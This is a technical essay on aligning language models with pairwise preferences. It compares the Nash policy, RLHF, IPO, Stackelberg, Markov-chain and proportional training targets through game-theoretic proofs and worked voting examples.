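Training a policy against a preference model can expose the model's errors, because the policy moves towards whatever the model favours. After three rounds of training against their 8B GPM, Zhang and colleagues' policy wrote answers about two thirds longer than at the start. With a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, answer length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest the GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers. It may also have learned that longer answers tend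 to win, and applied this to answers much longer than the ones judges had compared.

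## What should a model aim for when no answer beats all the others?

A preference model predicts the winner of each comparison, but a developer still has to decide which answers the policy should give. In a cycle of three, every answer loses to another. In the three-judge example, a policy that always answers A wins only a third of its comparisons with a rival that always answers C. Munos and colleagues therefore aim for the Nash policy, whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Here, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half its comparisons, whichever answers its rival gives.

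### Why such a policy always exists

Let v be the highest win rate that any policy can guarantee. The minimax theorem gives

v = max over π of (min over π' of P(π ≻ π')) = min over π' of (max over π of P(π ≻ π')).

The theorem applies because P(π ≻ π') is an average over the responses of both policies, so it is linear in each. The right-hand side is the lowest win rate to which an opponent can hold the first player. The opponent faces the same problem as the first player, since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π). If v is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, it is also the highest the opponent can guarantee, so the right-hand side is 1 − v. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, so v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

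The proof assumes that a player can choose any probability distribution over a finite set of responses. A real network can't produce every distribution, and it may be unable to produce the average of two policies even if it can produce each one. The guarantee therefore describes the ideal target, and a trained model may fall short of it.

Each response the Nash policy writes must win exactly half the time against the policy itself, because no response can win more than half and the policy's own responses average one half. In a cycle of three answers, this makes each answer's probability proportional to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the preferred answer's win probability minus one half. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats C with 0.60, and C beats A with 0.60. The margins are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, so the policy writes C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each.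 C gets the largest share because a rival could otherwise gain by writing A, which beats B by a wide margin, and only C beats A.

When answers tie, there can be more than one Nash policy. If judges split evenly between A and B and prefer both to C, any mixture of A and B is a Nash policy.

### What the KL penalty changes

Munos and colleagues train towards a version of the game in which both players pay for moving away from the starting model:

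P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It exists because the payoff is concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, which is enough for a more general minimax theorem. For uniqueness, suppose that π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies. Nobody playing against π₁ can gain by moving from π₁ towards π₂, and nobody playing against π₂ can gain by moving the other way. Add the two conditions together. The preference terms cancel, because P(π₁ ≻ π₂) and P(π₂ ≻ π₁) sum to one, and what remains is

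τ · [KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)] ≤ 0.

A divergence is never negative, so both must be zero, and the two policies are the same.

This unique policy has a familiar form:

π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π*|x)/τ) / Z(x).

It is the formula for reward-model RLHF with the score replaced by the response's probability of beating π*. Because π* appears on both sides, a developer can't compute it directly from the formula and has to approach it in steps.

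The penalty also weakens the guarantee. At the equilibrium,

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π' ‖ μ)].

The regularised Nash policy therefore wins at least half the time against any policy that stays as close to the starting model as it does. A policy further from the starting model may beat it.

### A population that shifts slightly

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects a divided population better than the best-scoring answer does. In their example, each of three groups has a preference in only one comparison and picks either answer with equal probability in the other two. Group 1 always picks B over A, group 2 always picks A over C, and group 3 always picks C over B. Group 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

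The population preferences are

- P(B ≻ A) = 2/3 − ε/2,
- P(A ≻ C) = 2/3 + ε/4,
- P(C ≻ B) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε this is a cycle, with margins of 1/6 − ε/2, 1/6 + ε/4 and 1/6 + ε/4. The margins add up to one half, so the margin rule gives a Nash policy that outputs A and B with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and C with probability 1/3 − ε. These probabilities change only slightly as ε passes through zero.

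The best-scoring answer does change suddenly as ε changes sign. Under equal sampling, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by their average win rate, so A ranks first when ε is positive and B when ε is negative. A policy that maximises only the reward therefore switches from always writing A to always writing B.

When ε = 1/30, the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. The Nash policy writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%, which doesn't match how many people want each answer. The smallest group insists on B, which gets 35%, while Group 3 makes up 35% of the population and insists on C, which gets 30%.

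The sudden switch also depends on leaving out the KL penalty. At ε = 1/30, the rewards of A and B differ by only about 0.07. With τ = 0.05 and a starting model that writes all three equally often, reward-model RLHF writes A about 56% of the time, C 29% and B 15%. As ε changes sign, the shares of A and B gradually swap. Even with the penalty, the reward's ranking depends on tiny differences in average win rate and doesn't reflect the cycle. At ε = 1/30, a rival that always answers B beats the RLHF policy 53% of the time, and no rival beats the Nash policy that often.

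### Two winners without a cycle

The choice of target matters even when the majority preferences form a perfect ranking. Suppose 41% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 10% rank them A, C, B, and the remaining 49% rank them B, C, A. These are the win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| **B** | 49% | – | 90% | 69.5% |
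| **C** | 49% | 10% | – | 29.5% |

A is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always answers A. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted under equal sampling scores B about 0.53 higher than A, which implies that 63% of people prefer B to A, although only 49% do. These preferences contain no cycle, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.20, slightly more than in the three-judge cycle.

The case for A is that most people would choose it over any alternative. If a company ships a model that answers B, a competitor can ship one that answers A, which most people would prefer. As in the colour example, B's lead in the reward also depends on how often the developer samples C, the weakest answer. B ranks first if C makes up more than 2.5% of the sampled answers, and otherwise A does.

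The case for B is that nearly half the population ranks A last, while 90% rank B first or second. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0 and their middle choice at s. Then A gives an average satisfaction of 0.51 and B gives 0.49 + 0.41s, so A comes out ahead only if people regard their second choice as almost worthless (s below about 0.05). A's majority is also small enough that sampling could reverse it. In about one in four random panels of 1,000 people, fewer than half would rank A first, and B would then be the panel's Condorcet winner.

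For a product that gives everyone the same answer, B seems the better choice unless the developer has evidence that the 51% care much more than the 49%. Pairwise preferences don't contain that evidence.

With a KL penalty, the Nash policy can end up between the two. If the starting model writes all three answers equally often, the regularised equilibrium policy at τ = 0.1 writes B 50% of the time, A 45% and C 5%. A becomes more common than B only when τ drops below about 0.07. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their summarisation experiments, the policy writes A 78% of the time and B 22%. A strong penalty keeps the policy writing C some of the time, and when C is common enough, B gains from beating it.

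Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a more general version of this connection in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They measure how far a table of pairwise preferences is from one given by differences of scores. When that distance is small, the regularised Nash policy and the reward-trained policy are nearly the same. One procedure for finding the Nash policy starts from μ and repeatedly computes the best reply to the current policy. Its first step gives almost the same policy as reward training, with each response scored by its average preference over the starting model's answers. Cycles and other preferences that don't fit a difference of scores begin to affect the policy at the second step.

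### Properties from voting theory

The Nash policy is Condorcet consistent, meaning that it always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists. A policy that always gives that answer beats every other policy more than half the time, so no other policy can guarantee a win rate of at least one half, as the Nash policy does.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how much this depends on using win probabilities as payoffs by replacing P(y ≻ y') with a function of it, Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). The game stays Condorcet consistent if and only if every probability of at least one half gives a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) and every probability below one half gives a payoff below Ψ(1/2). A preference model can therefore get the size of every majority wrong and still lead to the right winner, provided it correctly predicts which response the majority prefers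 in each pair. Small errors are unlikely to change that prediction when majorities are large, but in the 41/10/49 population, predicting 49% where the truth is 51% is enough to change the winner.

The Smith set is the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. If A, B and C form a cycle and all three beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C. If there are no exact ties, the ordinary Nash policy never produces D. Shi and colleagues show that, with a continuous payoff Ψ, the Nash policy also stays within the Smith set if, in addition, the winner always gains as much as the loser loses, so that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

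Log-odds payoffs also meet this condition. If Bradley-Terry holds, they are differences between scores, and each player does best by maximising its own average score, as in reward training without a KL penalty. When preferences form a cycle, the choice of payoff changes the mixture. In the earlier example with win rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60, C makes up 60% of the mixture if the payoffs are probabilities, 63% if they are log-odds, and a third if they record only which answer the majority prefers. Majority preferences alone don't determine which mixture is right.

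The Nash policy handles duplicates better than a Bradley-Terry reward. If a sample contains two exact copies of A, the copies can share A's probability and the other answers keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues add that this protection fails for approximate copies, however close they are. Suppose B beats A with 50.1% of the vote, and someone adds A', a copy of A with one word improved. If A' beats B with 50.1% and at least ties with A, the Nash policy switches from always writing B to always writing A', even though the available text and people's opinions of it have barely changed.

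When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy can write an answer less often because some people have moved it up their rankings. This violates monotonicity, which Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list among the standards that the Nash policy fails and the Borda rule meets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.60, so the Nash policy writes each answer a third of the time. If 10% of judges then move A from just below B to just above it, A beats B with probability 0.70. By the margin rule, C's probability rises to 50%, and A's falls to 25%.

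This follows from the game, since a stronger A makes the answer that beats A more useful. It is still awkward to explain to the judges whose votes caused it.

### How much satisfaction the votes can miss

Win rates measure how many people prefer an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can lower average satisfaction. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1, and picks y over y' with probability σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))). A higher β means that people choose their preferred answer more reliably. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations.

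The problem can arise with only two answers. Let β = 5, and suppose 19% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 81% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. The first group picks A more than 99% of the time, and the second picks B 62% of the time. B gets 50.5% of the vote overall, so the Nash policy always answers B, for an average utility of 0.081. Always answering A would give an average of 0.19, more than twice as much.

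The vote goes wrong because the logistic curve flattens. A utility gap of 1 moves a person's probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.993, a shift of 0.493. A tiny gap moves it by about 1.25 times its size. Per unit of utility, mild preferences therefore have up to 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times as much influence as the strongest ones. The general expression is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies only one comparison, no method can have a lower distortion than this. With unlimited comparisons, the Nash policy reaches that limit.

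Reward training does worse in these bounds, especially when a limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy near the starting model. The table gives the results for large β.

| Target | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion of reward training under a KL limit has no bound that depends on β alone. The Nash policy's bound, which compares it with the best policy inside the same KL limit, holds for any starting model and any limit. Halpern and colleagues report that the bound also holds under the usual KL penalty if the comparison is with policies no further from μ than the equilibrium is.

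This is the best theoretical argument for the Nash policy that doesn't depend on caring about head-to-head wins. But the guarantee is for the worst-case population, so the Nash policy can still do worse than the reward's favourite on a particular one. In the 41/10/49 population with evenly spaced utilities, the Nash policy delivers 0.51 and the reward's favourite delivers 0.695. The guarantee also gets weaker as people become more consistent, because consistent choices contain less information about how strongly people feel. Finally, distortion is a ratio, so it depends on the zero point of utility. Adding the same benefit to every answer would shrink the ratio without changing anyone's choices.

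Average utility isn't the only reasonable standard either. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many would call the first answer fairer. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't tell whether people are indifferent between two answers or split between strong opposite preferences. In some simplified models, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of judge. Response times might also help, since they can reflect how strongly a person feels. A developer who cares about the strength of preferences should probably collect more such data before debating which equilibrium to aim for.

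### Preparing for the worst opponent

Koriyama and Liang object that the Nash policy is too pessimistic because it is designed to do well against an adversary, which may be unnecessary in fine-tuning. Most users see only one answer, without a rival answer to compare it to.

This caution can greatly reduce how often the new model beats the starting model. Suppose the starting model for the 41/10/49 population writes all three answers equally often. Always answering A beats it 50.7% of the time, while always answering B beats it 63% of the time. A developer who wanted users to notice an improvement over the starting model would choose B.

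Kim and colleagues compared the two targets on only one set of real rankings, in which 1,297 people ranked 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. They simulated 100,000 pairwise comparisons per run. The reward target won 77.8% of comparisons against a policy that recommends films at random, only slightly more than the Nash policy's 77.1%. The Nash policy was harder to manipulate. When the fans of one film misreported their preferences to promote it, the film's probability rose by an average of 0.061 under the reward target and 0.012 under the Nash policy. The result suggests that the two targets can be close on ordinary tastes, although films are not answers to prompts and 20 options are few.

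A model is also compared head-to-head with real opponents, including competing models, later versions of itself and the other models on public leaderboards. Beating the starting model does not guarantee that a policy will beat any of these.

### Drawing the answer by lot

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy's guarantee holds only before the policy samples an answer. In the three-judge example, once it has sampled A, two of the three judges would prefer C. Randomising helps a rock-paper-scissors player because the opponent can't know in advance which move to beat, but it is less clear that it helps someone who asked a question.

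The alternative to a mixture is to give one answer from the cycle every time, which leaves the same two thirds of judges dissatisfied. Shi and colleagues regard the mixture as a way to preserve the diversity of human preferences. It does preserve variety, but chance decides which judge is satisfied. Each of the three judges gets their favourite a third of the time, whereas a model with a separate score for each judge could give them their favourite every time.

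Choosing at random is harmless when the answers are different styles of birthday poem, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to tell someone that a medicine is safe. If judges' preferences form a cycle on a factual question, the judges are probably rewarding something other than accuracy, and better judging would help more than randomising.

### Narrow majorities and minorities

Kim and colleagues raise a different problem, which occurs when a population is split almost evenly between two answers. The unpenalised Nash policy always writes the answer that slightly more than half prefer, so it switches completely if a small change in preferences reverses the majority. The smooth behaviour in Munos and colleagues' example therefore depends on the cycle in that example, and it disappears when there is a Condorcet winner. Reward training without a penalty has the same problem.

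The KL penalty helps preserve the minority's answer when the split is very close. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and τ = 0.008, a 51% majority makes the regularised Nash policy favour the majority's answer by 3.5 to 1, so the minority's answer still appears 22% of the time. With a 60% majority, the odds are about 270,000 to 1, so the minority's answer almost never appears.

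Kim and colleagues would prefer each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. The simplest rule of this kind picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. No method can follow this rule exactly using pairwise preferences alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons. Suppose half the people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and nobody ranks B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but half the people rank B first.

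Even a weaker form of proportionality conflicts with the Nash policy. Kim and colleagues ask only that each answer's probability be at least a fixed fraction of its share of first-place support. In the 41/10/49 population, that requires the policy to write B sometimes, while Condorcet consistency requires it to always write A, so no rule can satisfy both. In the film experiment, the reward target and the Nash policy each gave zero probability to at least one film that was somebody's favourite.

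In a related result, Shi and colleagues show that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. So a developer can't, in general, make answers appear in chosen proportions by redesigning the game's payoffs.

The loss of variety matters most when users can choose among several samples. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that the Nash policy gives the best possible guarantee for a single response, but that drawing more responses from it may add almost nothing. If 51% of users prefer one of two answers, the policy always writes that one, and the other 49% never see the answer they want. If it wrote both answers equally often, two samples would include a given user's favourite 75% of the time. They also show that the best win rate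 any method can guarantee with k samples against a rival's single response is k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four samples. Some policies reach this rate, but they have to be trained for that purpose.

Whether a model should sometimes give the answer a minority prefers depends on what the disagreement is about. If 49% of people like informal prose, a model that never writes it serves them badly. But if 10% of judges prefer a proof with an error in it, nobody benefits when the model writes that proof one time in ten. Disagreements about taste and correctness look the same in comparison data, so the developer has to decide which kind a prompt involves before choosing a target.

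## Which other training targets use pairwise preferences directly?

The Nash policy is chosen to do as well as possible against the strongest opponent it could meet. A developer with the same preference function may instead want, for example, a model that beats the one already in use or gives a better second answer when a user rejects the first. Each aim leads to a different policy, sometimes a very different one.

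### Winning against a fixed opponent

The smallest change to the preference game is to hold the opponent still. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study the objective

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ), with y drawn from π and y' drawn from q.

Here q is the distribution that produced the training responses, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the probability rises. They call the family ΨPO. Because q doesn't react to the policy, each response has a fixed average payoff g(y), and the optimum has the same form as in reward-model RLHF:

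π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z, where g(y) = Σ_z q(z) Ψ(P(y ≻ z)).

Suppose Ψ turns each probability into log-odds. If Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds of y over z are r(y) − r(z), so g(y) is the score of y minus a constant. The constant cancels, and the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. If Bradley-Terry fails, the scores can differ, and so can the optimal policies. In the 41/10/49 population from the previous section, with equal sampling, the average log-odds put B 0.69 above A, while a fitted Bradley-Terry reward puts B 0.53 above A.

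If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, g(y) is the Borda score, and the policy maximises its win rate against q, minus the KL penalty. This is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to keep that penalty effective when preferences are nearly certain. In the sky example, 73% of judges prefer the short answer. If the developer samples both answers equally often, their Borda scores are 0.615 and 0.385. At τ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the short answer are about 10 to 1 (e^2.3) under IPO, compared with 22,000 to 1 under RLHF. Even if every judge preferred the short answer, the IPO odds would rise only to 148 to 1.

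IPO needs neither a reward model nor a preference model. For each record, its loss is

(log(π(y_w)/μ(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/μ(y_l)) − 1/(2τ))².

At τ = 0.1, the target 1/(2τ) is 5. Of the 100 votes on the sky answers, 73 set the target for the log-ratio of short to long at +5 and 27 set it at −5. The squared loss is lowest at the average, 2.3, which matches the formula above. With more than two responses, a policy can't match a separate target for every pair, because each log-ratio is the difference between two terms, one for each response. Minimizing the loss then balances each response's wins and losses against all its opponents, which again gives the Borda score.

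That argument assumes that the developer draws both responses independently from q and that q covers every response the reference policy can generate. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data. The loss then has infinitely many minimisers, because it doesn't determine how often the policy should generate the missing response.

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but like a Bradley-Terry reward, it still depends on which responses the developer sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit solution to separate the effect of the sampling distribution from that of the reference policy. In the 2/3 cycle, if the reference policy produces A half the time and the developer samples all three responses equally, IPO returns the reference policy unchanged. If instead the reference policy produces all three equally and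 A makes up half the sample, IPO at τ = 0.1 returns a policy that produces C 48% of the time, A 31% and B 21%.

Azar and colleagues report one experiment, with four responses, in which IPO favoured the fourth and DPO favoured the first at τ = 0.1. The fourth response beats each of the others with probability 0.75, and the other three form a cycle in which the first beats the second with probability 0.99. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 0.99 probability, which they say skews it towards the first response. But if the responses are sampled equally often, the fourth has an average win rate of 0.69 and the first has 0.50, so a fully trained DPO policy should also favour the fourth. The way they sampled comparisons, or incomplete training, probably explains the result better than the objective does.

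*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO as optimising preference probabilities against a fixed policy, q. This limits IPO, because the objective doesn't measure how the trained policy would fare against any policy other than q. Replacing q with the trained policy itself turns the formula for π* into the equation for the regularised Nash policy.

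### Answering after seeing the first answer

In a cycle, the Nash policy writes an answer at random, and Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable in applications that need consistent output. Their alternative is a game in which the players move in turn, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A Leader writes a response y. A Follower sees y and writes y', trying to beat it. The objective is

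max over π of (min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y')]), with y drawn from π(·|x) and y' from ω(·|x, y),

plus a KL penalty for each player. With both penalties in place, the game has exactly one solution for any preference function.

Without penalties, the Leader gains nothing from randomising, because the Follower sees the actual response, not just the distribution it was drawn from. The Leader therefore picks the response with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. Suppose 40% of judges rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A's lowest win rate is 40%, against C. B's lowest is 35% and C's is 25%, so the Leader always writes A. The Nash policy would write A half the time, B 20% and C 30%. Because the Leader always writes A, a rival who always writes C beats it 60% of the time.

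One network can play both Leader and Follower, since the Follower's prompt is the conversation so far plus a request to improve the previous answer. The Follower is the more useful role because a user who dislikes the first response can ask it for another that most judges would prefer. In the cycle with three equal groups, the Follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. A user whose favourite is A has a 67% chance of seeing it within two responses and is certain to see it within three. Two independent draws from the Nash policy include A only 56% of the time.

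This comparison overstates the Follower's advantage. A model that sampled from the Nash policy without repeating answers would also reach 67% in two responses and 100% in three, so the whole gain in this example comes from avoiding duplicates. The Follower should have an advantage beyond this when there are many poor answers to skip. It still learns from the preferences of the whole population, and it has no information about why this particular user rejected the first answer.

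Koriyama and Liang start from the same idea and turn it into a target for a single policy. They build a Markov chain, a random process in which the next response depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from y to y' is

K(y → y') = μ(y') · exp(U(y, y')) / Z(y),

where U(y, y') is larger the more judges prefer y' to y. One choice is U(y, y') = (P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)/τ. Each step then gives the best KL-penalised reply to the response just written. The training target is the chain's stationary distribution, meaning the share of time it spends on each response in the long run. A response scores well if judges prefer it to the responses that the chain often visits. PageRank, the method that made Google's search engine famous, ranks web pages on a similar principle.

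If U is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the current response's score cancels from the formula. Every step is then an independent draw from the RLHF policy, so the chain reaches its stationary distribution immediately. When preferences are only slightly non-additive, the chain and the regularised Nash policy nearly coincide, but they can differ a lot when preferences are further from additive. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B with probability 0.80 and the other two wins have probability 0.60, the Nash policy produces C 60% of the time. As τ approaches zero, the chain always moves to the response that beats the current one, so it goes round the cycle and spends a third of its time on each response, regardless of the sizes of the majorities.

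The chain can also spend time on a poor answer. In the 41/10/49 population, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three answers equally often, C loses to both alternatives but has a 13% probability in the stationary distribution, compared with 5% in the Nash policy at the same τ. This happens because A wins both its comparisons by only 51 to 49, so the response after A is almost random, and the chain moves from A to C 32% of the time. It then leaves C for B almost at once.

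Koriyama and Liang point out that a reply conditioned on the current response can be preferred to it more often than an independent draw. In the 2/3 cycle, such a reply can win two thirds of the time, while an independent draw from the uniform policy wins half. They also calculate that a user with one favourite needs two responses on average to see it, compared with three from the Nash policy. A model that only avoided repeats would also need two.

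### Giving each group its share

Pairwise preferences don't reveal how many people rank each answer first, as the previous section showed, but they do limit those shares. Kim and colleagues use the limits to build a policy that is roughly proportional. Everyone who ranks y first must prefer y to each alternative, so the share who rank it first can't exceed

u(y) = min over y' ≠ y of P(y ≻ y').

In the 41/10/49 population, u is 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.10 for C, while the true shares are 0.51, 0.49 and 0. In some cycles, the bounds determine the shares exactly. For the cycle with win rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60, u is 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C. These bounds add up to one, so they must be the true shares if every judge has a consistent ranking.

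The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its bound u(y). This guarantees every group at least 1/Σu of its share, where Σu is the sum of the bounds over all answers. For the 41/10/49 population, Σu is 1.10, and the policy produces A 46% of the time, B 45% and C 9%. C gets 9% even though nobody ranks it first, because the policy is computed from the bounds without knowing the actual shares.

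Kim and colleagues prove that this rule meets four standards. It satisfies monotonicity, which the Nash policy fails, and the weaker form of proportionality that conflicts with Condorcet consistency. It is also Pareto efficient, so if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule favours the preferred answer. The fourth standard, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under this rule, a group with population share w can't raise its favourite answer's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting.

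The 41/10/49 population shows why that limit is useful. The 41% who rank the answers A, B, C could pretend to rank them A, C, B. This would lower B's average win rate to 49%, and an unpenalised reward policy would switch from always writing B to always writing A. Under the proportional rule, the same lie would hurt them, because it would raise the bound for C from 0.10 to 0.49 and lower A's probability from 46% to 34%.

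The guarantee is weak when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise preferences can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations. The guarantee was stronger in their film data, where the average bound over 20 films was 0.19, which implies a guarantee of about 26%. The rule achieved 49%.

Near-copies seem to me the larger obstacle for language models, and the formula handles them badly. Suppose we add a copy of B, and judges split evenly between the two copies. Each copy has a bound of 0.49, so together they receive 62% of the probability and A drops to 32%. A model that words one opinion in ten ways would greatly over-represent that opinion.

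A developer can also move gradually from proportionality to majority rule by multiplying each u(y) by exp(β · u(y)). Setting β = 0 gives the proportional rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest u(y), which is the one whose worst result is least bad. An unpenalised Stackelberg Leader picks the same answer.

### More opponents or more answers

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to several players. Each maximises its average win rate against all the others, with a KL penalty for diverging from the mixture of their policies. The varied opponents are meant to make the trained policy more robust. The averaged game adds little as a training target, though. Cai and Zheng observe that if everyone plays the two-player Nash policy, nobody can gain by changing, so that policy also solves the multiplayer game.

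Genuinely different opponents change the target. If the opponents are fixed outside models, averaging over them gives a win rate against one fixed mixture, which is IPO's objective with a different q. In the 41/10/49 population, B is the best answer to such a mixture whenever the opponents write C more than 2.5% of the time. Adding weak opponents for variety could therefore move the policy away from the Condorcet winner.

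Cai and Zheng also use several players, but to train a model whose users choose among k samples. In their game, each of k + 1 players writes one response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers its response to all k others. When all players use the same policy, each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time by symmetry. At equilibrium, no other response does better against k samples from that policy, so the policy reaches the k/(k + 1) guarantee mentioned in the previous section.

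For k = 2 and the 41/10/49 population, the equilibrium policy produces A 48% of the time, B 47% and C 4%. Two samples from it match or beat any single rival answer for at least 86% of users, above the guaranteed 67%. The unpenalised Nash policy always produces A, so two samples from it match or beat a rival's B for only 51% of users. If the user sees just one sample, the extra variety reduces the win rate only slightly, because a single sample still wins about 49% of the time against its worst opponent.

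C appears in this policy although it loses both its pairwise contests. If both samples are A, the 49% who rank A last would rather have C, and if both are B, another 10% would. Pairwise preferences alone don't determine which policy meets this target. The previous section described two populations in which every comparison is a tie. In the one where nobody ranks B first, offering A and C together gives everyone their favourite, but in the other, half the people would still prefer B. A developer who wants this target needs an assumption about how individual users' preferences vary, or data in which people choose from more than two answers.

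### Allowing for errors in the preference model

All of these targets treat P(y ≻ y') as known, when in practice a network estimates it. One response is to assume that each estimate could be wrong by up to ε in either direction, and to maximise the win rate in the worst case. Against an opponent who always writes z, the policy is then sure of

P(π ≻ z) − ε · (1 − π(z)).

The factor 1 − π(z) appears because a response always ties with itself, whatever the network estimates. Writing the opponent's answer some of the time therefore reduces the uncertainty. In the 41/10/49 population with ε = 0.02, always writing A guarantees a win rate of 49%, since A's narrow win over B might be a narrow loss. Writing A three quarters of the time and B one quarter guarantees 49.25%. The improvement is tiny, but the policy no longer depends entirely on a majority that the preference model can't measure reliably.

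The same reasoning goes wrong when the preference model has learned nothing about a response. Suppose A is a normal answer, D is a strange one, and P(A ≻ D) could be anything from 0 to 1. Only matching the opponent's response guarantees a tie, so a policy that must guard against both A and D writes each half the time, although nobody has ever judged D. Holding the opponent fixed avoids this. If the opponent always writes A, the cautious policy writes A too, because A is sure to tie and D might lose every time. A developer who wants protection from errors should therefore restrict the opponent to responses on which the preference model is reliable, for example with a strong KL penalty on the opponent.

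### The targets on the same two examples

The table below applies each target to the 2/3 cycle and the 41/10/49 population, assuming exact preferences. In both cases, the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often. For the cycle, the developer samples A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each; for the population, the developer samples all three equally. Only RLHF and IPO depend on the sampling. If the developer also sampled equally for the cycle, their penalised policies would write each answer a third of the time, as the Nash policy does.

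The effect of a given τ differs between rows. RLHF applies it to log-odds, which change about four times as fast as probabilities when preferences are close to even. In the cycle, RLHF at τ = 0.4 writes A, B and C 31%, 21% and 48% of the time, matching IPO at τ = 0.1 after rounding. In the 41/10/49 population, it writes them 20%, 76% and 4% of the time, which is also close to IPO. Most of the gap between the RLHF and IPO rows therefore comes from the scale of the penalty. Their difference from the Nash policy has another cause, since without a penalty both choose B while the Nash policy chooses A.

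Each cell gives the rounded percentages for A / B / C. The Stackelberg row shows the Leader's response, with τ = 0.1 for both players in the penalised columns. The Markov chain's "no penalty" entries are the limits as τ approaches zero. A dash marks a target that has no KL penalty in the form described here.

| Target | Cycle, τ = 0.1 | Cycle, no penalty | 41/10/49, τ = 0.1 | 41/10/49, no penalty |
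|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 15 / 3 / 82 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.5 / 99.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| IPO | 31 / 21 / 48 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 21 / 73 / 5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Nash policy | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 45 / 50 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Stackelberg Leader | 33 / 33 / 33 | Any mixture | 42 / 56 / 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Markov chain | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 39 / 48 / 13 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Population-proportional | – | 33 / 33 / 33 | – | 46 / 45 / 9 |
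| Two samples, user chooses | – | 33 / 33 / 33 | – | 48 / 47 / 4 |
| Worst case, ε = 0.02 | – | 33 / 33 / 33 | – | 75 / 25 / 0 |

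## How is a language model trained towards the equilibrium?

One can calculate the Nash policy by hand for three answers with known preferences, but a language model can write too many responses to list, so training has to approach the equilibrium in steps, using samples. In self-play, the obvious method, the model answers a prompt twice, a judge picks the better answer, and training makes that answer more likely. When preferences form a cycle, simple self-play circles the equilibrium without reaching it. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

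### Why simple self-play goes round in circles

The textbook form of self-play is the multiplicative-weights update, also called Hedge:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2]) / Z_t.

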